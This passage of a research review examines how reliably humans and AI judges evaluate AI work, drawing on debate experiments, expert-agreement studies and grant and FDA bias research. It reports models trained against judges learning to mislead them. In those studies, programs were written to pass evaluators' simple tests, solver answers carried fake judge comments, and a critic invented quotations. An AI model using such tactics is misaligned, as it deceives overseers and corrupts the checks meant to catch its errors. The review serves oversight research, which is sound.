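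They then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, and half of them also read short AI-written arguments for both answers. Those who only chatted were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-3.5 alone. Those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score. Participants' own judgment did not improve on GPT-3.5's answers, and those who only chatted would have scored higher by copying them.

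The main experiment gave judges far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question they:

1. stated how likely each of the two answers was to be right;
2. read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were correct most of the time but not always, and revised their estimate;
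3. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online;
4. gave a final estimate.

Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time, the other group 74%, and GPT-4 itself 75%. People spent about 16 hours each on research, but neither group was more accurate than if it had copied GPT-4's answers.

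The most worrying result is that, on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, participants became more confident in the wrong answer after reading it, and more confident still after trying to check it. Checking had some value, since participants moved further towards right answers than towards wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute the problem to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants often treated a failure to find evidence against GPT-4's answer as support for it. One participant who defended a wrong answer reported "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

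Finding no contradiction is only weak evidence that an answer is right if the search would probably have missed one. Suppose a 20-minute search exposes a wrong answer one time in five and never casts doubt on a right one. A judge who starts out 75% confident in an answer should rise to only 79% after finding no contradiction, and drop to zero after finding one. Across all the wrong answers, average confidence should therefore fall from 75% to 63%, but in the experiment it rose.

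Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. Every participant saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of a biased search from those of web pages that would have misled any non-expert. The suggested research questions were also mediocre. Specialists who reviewed the questions for the answers GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% were likely to point a non-expert towards the truth. Recchia and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for expert judges or for fuller forms of debate. But they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading AI system that simply argued for its own answer.

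AI judges also have initial biases, and not all of these favour the system under review. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped two of the AI judges mainly by getting them to reject wrong solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 initially rejected solutions too readily, and the critic helped it mainly by getting it to accept correct ones.

### Style and speaking order

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people who had not read a detective story each read one finished debate about it and named the culprit. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment and left the other side's unchanged. Some rewrites were longer, some used professional-sounding jargon, some contained logical fallacies, and some relied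 on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to whatever one hears first.

Compared with a neutral debate, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Moving the rewriting from one side to the other would therefore change the share of judges choosing a given suspect by about 17 points. Estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the study does not establish a ranking. Greater length had the highest estimate, but the longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, and a judge who gives that reason some weight isn't necessarily making a mistake.

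The researchers had also tested the rewritten debates on six AI models before showing them to people. They kept a debate only if it moved at least one model towards the rewritten side and moved none away, and they regenerated the rest until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of arguments selected for persuasiveness, and a debater who is merely long-winded may gain less. But training an AI system to win debates would also select for persuasiveness, so the filter makes the experiment a better guide to the risk from such training than to the effect of ordinary arguments. The size of the effect could also differ outside detective stories, for example in a scientific dispute.

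Speaking order appeared to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, so this compares two of the four stories with the other two, and some of the 22-point gap may reflect which stories were harder. Running each debate in both orders would show how much of the gap is due to speaking order.

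Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side the researchers had rewritten. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the tactic may have protected them, but the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so people may instead have been quicker to call a side biased once they had decided against it.

### Training against people

The researchers in the detective study wrote misleading arguments on purpose, but training can also produce them unintentionally. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now far out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Wen and colleagues trained both against automatic stand-ins for human approval, then asked people to assess the output from before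 and after training.

Thirty-five people judged the answers about passages, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronics judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the chance to run their own tests. None of the judges knew which version of a model had produced the output. For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two rewards, one fitted to people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other to general preferences between chatbot replies.

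| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. In the first row, it left people who had the full passage judging less accurately than chance.

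Reduced effort does not explain the judges' errors, because the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for nine of the ten students and for more than 70% of the judges in each of the passage experiments, so a developer could not have solved the problem by dismissing the worst judges.

The programming results show how a model can exploit judges it has never interacted with. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot that the students usually checked a program with a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. The trained model then wrote faulty programs that passed all the tests the students wrote themselves, though it had never seen those tests. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, which made the students rely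 on testing even more. Judge hacking was possible even though the students knew how to program, because their way of checking was predictable.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. So the problem came from the reward rather than from training itself. The researchers did not compare judges of different ability or give anyone unlimited time, so their results don't show how much more training it would take to fool an expert.

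### Training against AI judges

The later training experiments used only AI judges. In their account of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind researchers explain that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), too much for a person to read quickly enough to reward the attempt. They expect current AI systems to judge the training of the next ones, while people design the rules and audit the results.

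The less often a system is right, the more false approval it can win. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied AI judges with no reference answer to compare against and reports that false approval is at most 1 minus the system's accuracy. A system that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points of false approval, but one that is right 40% of the time can gain up to 60. Hard tasks therefore leave the most room for false approval. Zhou saw the same pattern without any training, when selecting the best-rated of several answers to problems in programming and competition mathematics.

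The DeepMind team also used competition-style mathematics, where an answer key showed when the judge was wrong. One model played both solver, which proposed an answer, and critic, which attacked it. A weaker model then judged the exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The team did not train the judge to correct its mistakes, so it stayed the same throughout.

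Without a critic, the solver soon found the judge's weak points. Most of its answers came to include fake comments from the judge or a critic, and the judge gave high marks to wrong answers that contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although nobody had altered the judge. With a critic, the judge kept working through the solutions step by step. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Avoiding the decline that followed without a critic matters more than the two-point gain, because on a task with no answer key, developers could not tell when the decline had begun.

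But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, its critiques were so long that it won almost every exchange and accuracy collapsed, so the team had to limit them to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, the critic mixed genuine objections with quibbles about the question's wording. Late in training, it rarely acknowledged that a solution was right, despite instructions to do so. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations and misreadings, which the judge often believed. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable, even though the solver's replies were strident too.

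*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts these results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. Their solver also became more accurate, but their critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. The DeepMind team points out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems before training. Both experiments suggest that a critic will mislead the judge if it is rewarded for doing so, but their results differ on whether a few restrictions can limit the damage.

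The DeepMind judge may also have resisted correct arguments. In a separate test, the team used the answer key to reward the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not the solver was right. The critic improved slowly, although the same kind of model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge held too firmly to its first impression. If the second explanation is right, the same judge had both faults described at the start of this section, since it gave way to long-winded criticism but not to a correct argument.

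In a preliminary run, the team asked the judge to pick the better of two solutions, as human raters usually do. The solver exploited this judge faster than one that saw a single solution.

Whether a dishonest critic matters depends on what the verdict is for. The DeepMind team is mostly unconcerned about dishonest critics in training, because developers keep only the solver's opening answer and discard the critic afterwards. The team compares the critic to a defence lawyer, who should argue as hard as possible whatever the truth, but worries that a word limit may also cut off objections that need more room. In an audit, the verdict is the final result. If a critic frightened the judge of the warfarin dispute into condemning a model whose medical advice was sound, there would be no later training stage in which the mistake could prove harmless.

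## How reliable are experts at grading AI work?

Two professionals who grade the same piece of AI work usually agree, but they disagree often enough that one expert's verdict on a borderline case is weak evidence. On technical questions with a single right answer, leading AI systems now make so few mistakes that when a system's answer differs from the expert's answer key, the key is often wrong.

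### How often experts agree

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests chatbots on medical conversations. To check its automatic grading, OpenAI had physicians decide whether individual answers met set criteria, for example on when to refer someone to emergency care. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, which is better than chance, but not enormously better. Two people who said yes at random 77% of the time, as often as the physicians did, would disagree on about 35%. Nearly all the cases had only two graders, so a disagreement usually left no majority.

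A few unusually harsh or lenient physicians do not explain the disagreement. Excluding the seven most extreme graders reduced it by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians who graded cases in their own specialty also disagreed about as often as the others. This was a weak test, however, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

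Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty of either kind. If a man asks about ibuprofen without mentioning that he takes warfarin, one physician may pass an answer that would suit most people, while another fails it for not asking what else he takes. Fuller case descriptions should therefore prevent some disagreements without any change of judges, but the effect is modest, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

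Professionals in other fields were about as consistent. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI collected work tasks from 44 occupations. On 220 of the tasks, graders from the relevant occupation compared AI work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. If a grader's score h is 1 for preferring the AI work, 0 for preferring the human work and 0.5 for a tie, the agreement between two graders is

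agreement = 1 − |h₁ − h₂|.

Agreement between expert graders averaged 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected if two graders tossed coins. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. As AI work approaches professional quality, a single expert's preference becomes less informative.

Other professionals then re-examined comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these ratings, they thought GPT-5's work was better. In about 29% they called it bad or catastrophic, and in most of the rest they judged it usable but weaker than the human version. A lost comparison could therefore reflect a dangerous mistake or just one grader's taste.

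The graders' written explanations show that they rewarded presentation as well as accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1, which did especially well on layout, had the best overall results, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. It is reasonable to reward layout in slides for a client, but an auditor checking a safety claim should give it almost no weight. Neither HealthBench nor GDPval had laypeople grade the same work, so we can't tell from their results whether professionals are less swayed by presentation than laypeople.

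AI graders can match physicians' verdicts about as well as other physicians do. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on clinical language models, reports that the AI model Gemma-4-31B had a macro-F1 score of 0.698 against physicians' verdicts on HealthBench, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. The higher score doesn't make Gemma the better judge, because a grader that always gave the most popular verdict would tend to agree with individual physicians more than they agree among themselves, even on questions where most of them were wrong.

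Graders with similar agreement scores can still differ systematically in the scores they give. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, scored 0.709 on the same measure. But when both graded the same language model on HealthBench's hardest questions, Gemma gave it a score 11.6 points higher than the one OpenAI had published.

### Finding the flaw

Ideally, an expert should be able to both recognize flawed reasoning and say what is wrong with it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) compared human experts with AI models on both tasks. The first pair of columns below gives F1 scores for telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, where 1 is perfect. The second pair gives the share of flawed items for which the judge identified the actual error.

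| Material | Human judge | Sound or flawed: human | Sound or flawed: best model | Error identified: human | Error identified: best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to medical exam questions | One clinician | 0.55 | 0.94 | 34% | 80% |
| Sentences about surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 0.94 | 0.94 | 85% | 82% |
| Sentences about Lojban | One expert | 0.92 | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |

The single clinician did badly. Calling every exam solution sound would have scored 0.44. But the researchers had deliberately chosen questions hard for AI models and established the right verdicts by consulting several clinicians. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that a group might have done better. The surgery results are consistent with that, although those judges were checking single sentences, which may have been easier. The models date from 2025, so the figures may understate what AI judges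 can do now.

### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A world expert in the relevant area could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The researchers asked for numerical answers so that they could check them against the experts' solutions without relying on anyone's judgment of the reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. It attempted the full set only once under these conditions, so another run might give a slightly different score.

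At first, Astra seemed to have done worse, because several more of its answers contradicted the experts' solutions. When the researchers consulted the experts about these problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every case.

Faulty answer keys are common in older physics tests too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions from six sets. In four of the sets, the physicists reviewed the 250 questions where automatic graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model. They attributed 143 cases to a defective question or reference answer, 95 to the automatic grader, and only 12 to errors by the model. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

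The physicists could see the model's answers while they assessed the questions, and the earlier experiments on confirmation bias suggest this could have made them too generous. Many of the 143 defects were also ambiguities or missing assumptions rather than wrong reference answers. Even so, the 95 grader errors alone far outnumber the model's genuine mistakes.

An expert's reference answers are a good substitute for the truth only while the expert makes far fewer mistakes than the system being tested. Suppose an expert's answer key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A model that is right 60% of the time will be wrong on about 380 questions where the key is right, and right on about 30 where the key is wrong. A model that is right 98% of the time will be wrong on about 19 questions where the key is right, and right on about 49 where the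 key is wrong, so most of its disagreements with the key are due to the expert's mistakes. A developer who trained this model on the key would penalise it for correct answers.

Rechecking disagreements, as the physicists did, solves only part of the problem. If an expert and a model have both learned the same mistake from the literature, their answers will match and nobody will have a reason to recheck them. Rechecking also works best where there is a calculation to repeat. If the haematologist and the chatbot disagree about how much bleeding risk a patient should accept, she can reconsider her view, but no calculation would settle the question.

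### What machine-checked proof can settle

Proof checkers such as Lean remove the need for a person to judge a mathematical argument. These programs accept a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a confident tone or impressive length makes no difference. AI systems have solved major open problems in mathematics, and Chandra and colleagues cite a Lean version of one solution, which concerns a conjecture about when random grids contain an infinite connected cluster.

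A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians think it means, because a correct proof of a mistranslated statement proves the wrong thing. This takes expertise, but it is usually much less work than checking a long proof. The larger limitation is that many important claims aren't mathematical. A proof could establish that a program calculates warfarin doses exactly as its specification requires, but not that the specification is safe for an elderly patient with failing kidneys.

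Bowkis and colleagues call tasks "crisp" if they have clear criteria for success, and give proving a mathematical result as an example. "Fuzzy" tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong. They say this category includes much of the research needed to make AI systems safe, because researchers can't safely release a system that might be dangerous just to see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect tests and decide how much those tests prove.

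### Errors that get past expert reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues criticise a plan in which AI systems gradually take over safety research on their own successors. They argue that even if these systems don't deliberately sabotage the research, it could contain serious errors that nobody notices. One reason is that training AI systems for human approval doesn't correct the errors that reviewers miss.

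Suppose an AI system's research contains 100 errors, 90 of familiar kinds and 10 subtle. Expert reviewers catch 95% of the familiar errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find about 87 in total. Then suppose that training against these reviewers removes all but one of the familiar errors and none of the subtle ones. The reviewers will now find only about two of the remaining 11. The research has improved, but the reviewers are likely to overestimate how much, because they find so little wrong with it. Their catch rate has fallen from about 87% to about 18%, so anyone who relied on their earlier record would be badly misled. In practice, training can also increase the number of errors that reviewers miss, as it did when students checked programs for Wen and colleagues.

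AI systems may also make mistakes that experts have never had to look for. For example, an AI system testing a model for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model. Any specialist would understand the problem once someone pointed it out, but a reviewer might never think to check the file name, because human researchers would be unlikely to make this mistake.

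Science usually recovers from errors that reviewers miss, because later experiments expose them. Physicists widely believed in the nineteenth century that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but later abandoned the idea when experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't count on such correction, because the first sign of a mistake might be a dangerous system already in use. The argument is weaker for a chatbot's medical advice, where hospital records could eventually reveal a bleeding risk that every reviewer had missed, though only after patients had been harmed.

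Bowkis and colleagues expect that choosing and training judges carefully would help, but probably not enough. They would rather break hard questions into easier ones, though they accept that experts may disagree about some of those too. Their paper presents an argument, not an experiment, so it doesn't estimate how many errors a well-chosen expert would miss.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

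Some questions draw on more fields than any one expert knows. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose asking specialists only about their own fields. Suppose an AI system diagnoses patients by choosing one of four diseases, one each of the heart, lungs, blood and gut. For each patient, the evaluators pick one of the four specialists at random and ask whether the patient has the disease in that specialist's field. If the haematologist says no, she has ruled out the blood disease, but the patient could still have any of the other three.

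These negative answers are enough to estimate how often the AI system is right. A correct diagnosis will never be the option that the specialist ruled out. A wrong diagnosis has a one in three chance of being that option, because there are three wrong options and the evaluators chose the specialist at random. The system's errors are therefore three times as common as its clashes with specialists. If it clashes with them in 10% of these cases, it is wrong in about 30% and right in about 70%. More generally, with K options and no clash in a share q of the cases,

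accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

The drawback is that evaluators need more cases. To match the precision of n full diagnoses, they need n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) negative answers, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. For a system that is right 70% of the time, that is nearly four times as many with four options and more than 12 times as many with ten. When a specialist says yes, the evaluators learn the full diagnosis, and Yin and colleagues show how to combine these diagnoses with the negative answers. They tested the method on medical and financial question sets, and also used the resulting scores to improve AI systems automatically.

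The formula is accurate only if specialists never rule out the right answer. If each specialist missed one in five patients who had the disease in their field, a system that was right 70% of the time would appear to be right only about 59% of the time. Including more patients would not correct this error.

The method also estimates accuracy across many cases, so it can't settle a dispute about one of them. It needs a fixed list of answers that divides neatly between specialties, and there is no such list for whether the chatbot's medical advice is safe. A haematologist could reject the ibuprofen reply because of the bleeding risk, and a kidney specialist because of possible kidney damage. But if neither objected, the advice could still be dangerous for a reason outside both fields.

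## Are better-informed evaluators also more partial?

Scientists who review grant applications know more about research close to their own, and they also tend to favour it. In the most direct measurement of both effects, the benefit of the extra knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from favouritism. But closeness to a subject can also make experts harsher, so it isn't safe to assume which way an expert will be biased.

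### Knowing a field and favouring it

Committees of working scientists score applications for medical research grants at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) uses the committees' decisions to separate reviewers' knowledge from their preferences. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), explains the method in detail and applies it to 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005.

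Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH rules already barred coauthors, colleagues and former supervisors from taking part, so closeness mostly meant a shared research interest. If close applicants win more often, reviewers may be favouring their own field, or they may be better at recognising good work in it. To tell these explanations apart, Li needed to know how good every application was, including the rejected ones.

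Applicants for these grants had usually done much of the research before they applied, and they often published it even if the NIH turned them down. Li therefore matched each application to papers the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, and counted how often other scientists later cited those papers. The grant money would rarely have arrived in time to affect them.

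Another difficulty was that reviewers are more likely to have cited good scientists. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have similar publication records but less influence. Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent ones. Someone cited by one permanent member should be about as good a scientist as someone cited by one temporary member, but the reviewer whose work is close to theirs has more influence.

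In simplified form, Li estimated

chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × closeness × quality,

where closeness reflects whether permanent members had cited the applicant. If c is positive, close applicants have an advantage however good their work is, which is bias. If d is positive, quality makes more difference to the decision when a close permanent member is present, which is expertise.

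For each additional permanent committee member close to an applicant's work, bias raised the applicant's chance of funding by about 0.5 percentage points, roughly the same effect as 70 extra future citations. Committees also responded about 60% more strongly to quality in work that a permanent member knew well. An extra 100 future citations raised an application's chances by 1.09 percentage points with a close permanent member and 0.67 points without one.

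Li then estimated which applications would have won funding if committees had treated applicants close to permanent members like everyone else, removing both the bias and the extra knowledge. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2–3% fewer citations and publications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss in the published study at around 3%. Even so, Li concludes only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

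This estimate is calculated from past decisions, and nobody tested it by replacing the reviewers. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a reviewer who backs fashionable research will look well informed. Li told the American Economic Association that a field that looks like an old boys' club may put talented people off entering it, and citations don't capture that harm. Committees also differed by much more than closeness could explain. In the worst quarter to third of them, better applications were less likely to win. Finding out what those committees were doing wrong could improve decisions more than any rule about close reviewers.

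In Li's theoretical model, a committee may do well to follow a biased expert's advice if the bias is small enough. Suppose an application deserves funding if its quality is at least 7 out of 10, and a reviewer values work in her own field as if it were one point better than it is. She will recommend every application in her field that she believes is above 6. Her bias changes her advice only on applications she believes are between 6 and 7, and her advice on the rest is as good as an impartial expert's. The committee gains by following her as long as the applications she recommends average at least 7. If her bias were five points, she would recommend almost everything, and the committee should ignore her recommendations because it would learn so little from them. The haematologist's consulting fees would likewise do limited harm if they affected her verdict only on borderline advice.

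### Experts who are harsher on their own field

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found a lean in the opposite direction. They ran part of a real grant competition at a US medical school, with 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers, only some of whom worked on such diseases. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

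Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals that were closer to their own expertise. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, which is large given that scores typically varied by about 1.7 points after the researchers adjusted for proposal quality and evaluator strictness. When the researchers simulated a ranking using only the closest experts' scores, proposals moved by more than 30 places on average.

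If expertise only reduced noise, outsiders' scores would vary more than experts' but have the same average. Boudreau and colleagues considered whether experts were marking down rivals, but judged that this didn't fit the overall pattern. They think experts give lower scores because they notice more. A proposal's promise is usually easy to see, while spotting problems with its feasibility takes knowledge, so most of what an expert notices and an outsider misses counts against the proposal.

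On that explanation, the outsiders, not the experts, may have misjudged the proposals. Boudreau and colleagues designed the experiment to work without knowing the proposals' true quality, so it can't show whether experts were too harsh or outsiders too generous. They did find signs that the experts' ranking was more meaningful than an average over a larger, less expert group, especially among the best proposals. Similarly, a haematologist who scores the chatbot's medical advice lower than the bus driver does may be biased against chatbots, or may have noticed the bleeding risk.

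The two grant studies may have reached different results because their reviewers worked under different conditions. NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications together. Boudreau and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to attribute Li's result to closeness alone. A reviewer might argue for an idea from a scientist whose work they use, but criticize the same idea when they read it alone and without the scientist's name. That would explain both results, though neither study tested it.

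A third study, of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's grants, found that experts judged proposals better but were also too generous. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, analysed 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals and measured expertise by comparing each proposal's text with the evaluator's own publications. Only scores from evaluators who knew the subject predicted how well funded projects later did. Evaluators who had published in prestigious journals had more influence on funding decisions, but their scores were no better at predicting success.

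Yet the experts also made larger errors on average. Their negative opinions were accurate, but the projects they praised most highly often did much worse than they expected. Franzoni and colleagues could observe results only for funded proposals and had to correct for this statistically. They could not tell whether the experts overrated the importance of their field, looked for evidence to confirm a first impression, or deliberately promoted weak projects.

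An expert's scores can be informative and still be further from the truth than a novice's. Suppose three proposals deserve 7, 6 and 5 out of 10. An expert who gives them 9, 8 and 7 puts them in the right order but is two points too generous each time. A novice who gives all three a 6 has a smaller average error but is no help in choosing between them. The expert would be better at comparing two chatbot answers, provided she was equally generous to both. In an audit of whether a model's advice is safe enough, the same generosity could lead her to pass a model that should fail.

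### Financial ties and votes on new drugs

The haematologist in the warfarin dispute also takes money from the developer. Evidence on how much this matters comes from the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where outside experts vote on questions about new drugs. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011 with their reported financial interests.

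The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds that a member with ties votes for the drug's sponsor with the odds for a member without ties. The last column converts them into percentages, assuming for illustration that members without ties vote for the sponsor 60% of the time.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Votes for the sponsor, if 60% without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
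| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

Members with ties to both sides did not vote detectably differently from members with none. This may be because someone paid by several competing firms has less reason to please any one of them. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for members tied only to the sponsor. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) found that members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members without ties.

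The strong result for advisory boards doesn't prove that the payments changed anyone's mind. Companies may invite doctors who already think well of their drugs. If so, ending the payments wouldn't change the doctors' opinions, but a committee that wanted impartial members would still have reason to exclude them. Experts hired by one side in a court case raise a similar problem.

*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak positive link between members' financial ties and votes for approval when it used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. Members' level of expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than financial ties did.

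Many drugs deserve approval, so a vote for the sponsor isn't necessarily a mistake. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, tried to estimate members' skill separately from the bias associated with their industry ties. Members with ties had published more and won more NIH grants, and Kyle and Camara estimated that they were both more skilled and more inclined to vote for a drug. Removing the ties would have changed members' votes only slightly.

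An act of Congress that effectively excluded members with conflicts of interest from FDA committees sharply lowered the committees' average expertise, and Cooper and Golec report that votes for approval went up. If industry money had been behind most approvals, we would expect those votes to have fallen. Less expert members may have overlooked more of the drugs' faults, as the outsiders in the medical school's grant competition may have overlooked flaws in proposals, but the drugs under review could also have changed.

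Lay members don't guarantee impartiality either. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives, and *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) points out that some of them work with advocacy groups that drug companies help fund. The FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to those of its scientists. A patients' group that nominated a lay judge for the warfarin dispute would need to disclose its donors too.

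### Does skill make partisanship worse?

People with no money at stake can still want one side to be right, and a skilled reasoner might be better at finding excuses to agree with it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* by asking participants what a small, easily misread table of results showed. The same numbers were about a treatment for a skin rash for some participants and a ban on carrying concealed handguns for others.

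*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a similar example of why the task is hard. In its invented data, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. The cities with gun control did better, because crime rose in 75% of them and in 84% of the others, but the large number 223 makes gun control look harmful. People who dislike gun control may stop at that first impression because it suits them, while people who support it have a reason to work out the percentages.

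Kahan and colleagues found more political disagreement about evidence among people who were good with numbers. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the disagreement came from poor reasoning. They proposed that numerate people used their skill selectively, checking the figures only when their first impression was unwelcome. They called this motivated numeracy. If it were common, choosing the most capable judges could make an oversight panel more partisan.

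Later studies have mostly failed to reproduce the finding. Ballarini and Sloman reported an early failure, but a guest post for Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) also failed to find the effect. That objection is harder to make against this study because the researchers fixed their plan in advance and had a large enough sample to expect to see the effect.

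Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, then tested a nationally representative sample of Americans on five contentious issues. Participants read the table more accurately when the result suited their politics, even after the researchers controlled for participants' prior beliefs. More numerate participants were more accurate whether or not the result suited them, and numeracy did not increase the partisan bias.

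*Motivated reasoning about climate change* measures the overall size of people's bias separately from its direction. More numerate people were less biased overall, and their own attitudes did not pull them further in one direction than less numerate people's did. The paper notes that skill could help people both to weigh evidence fairly and to rationalise what they already believe, with the balance depending on the circumstances. On present evidence, motivated numeracy is a poor reason to avoid capable judges, and a better reason for caution is that they can be partisan too.

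Professional training may reduce partisanship within the profession's own subject. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave legal problems to sitting judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public. The problems included legally irrelevant details that would appeal to people on one side of politics. Members of the public answered in line with their political values, and the students did too, slightly less strongly, but the judges and lawyers did not.

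The same judges were as politically divided as the public over climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, so their resistance did not extend to every subject. A haematologist might therefore assess a bleeding risk fairly whatever she thinks of technology companies, but still let her opinion of them affect her answer on whether chatbots should give medical advice at all. Agreement among judges also does not prove that they were right, because legal training could give them all the same mistaken habit.

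### How much bias is expertise worth?

Whether to prefer a biased expert or a neutral novice depends on how large the expert's bias is compared with the novice's extra noise. Suppose the safety of the chatbot's medical advice has a true value T on some scale, and a judge gives it the score

score = T + b + e.

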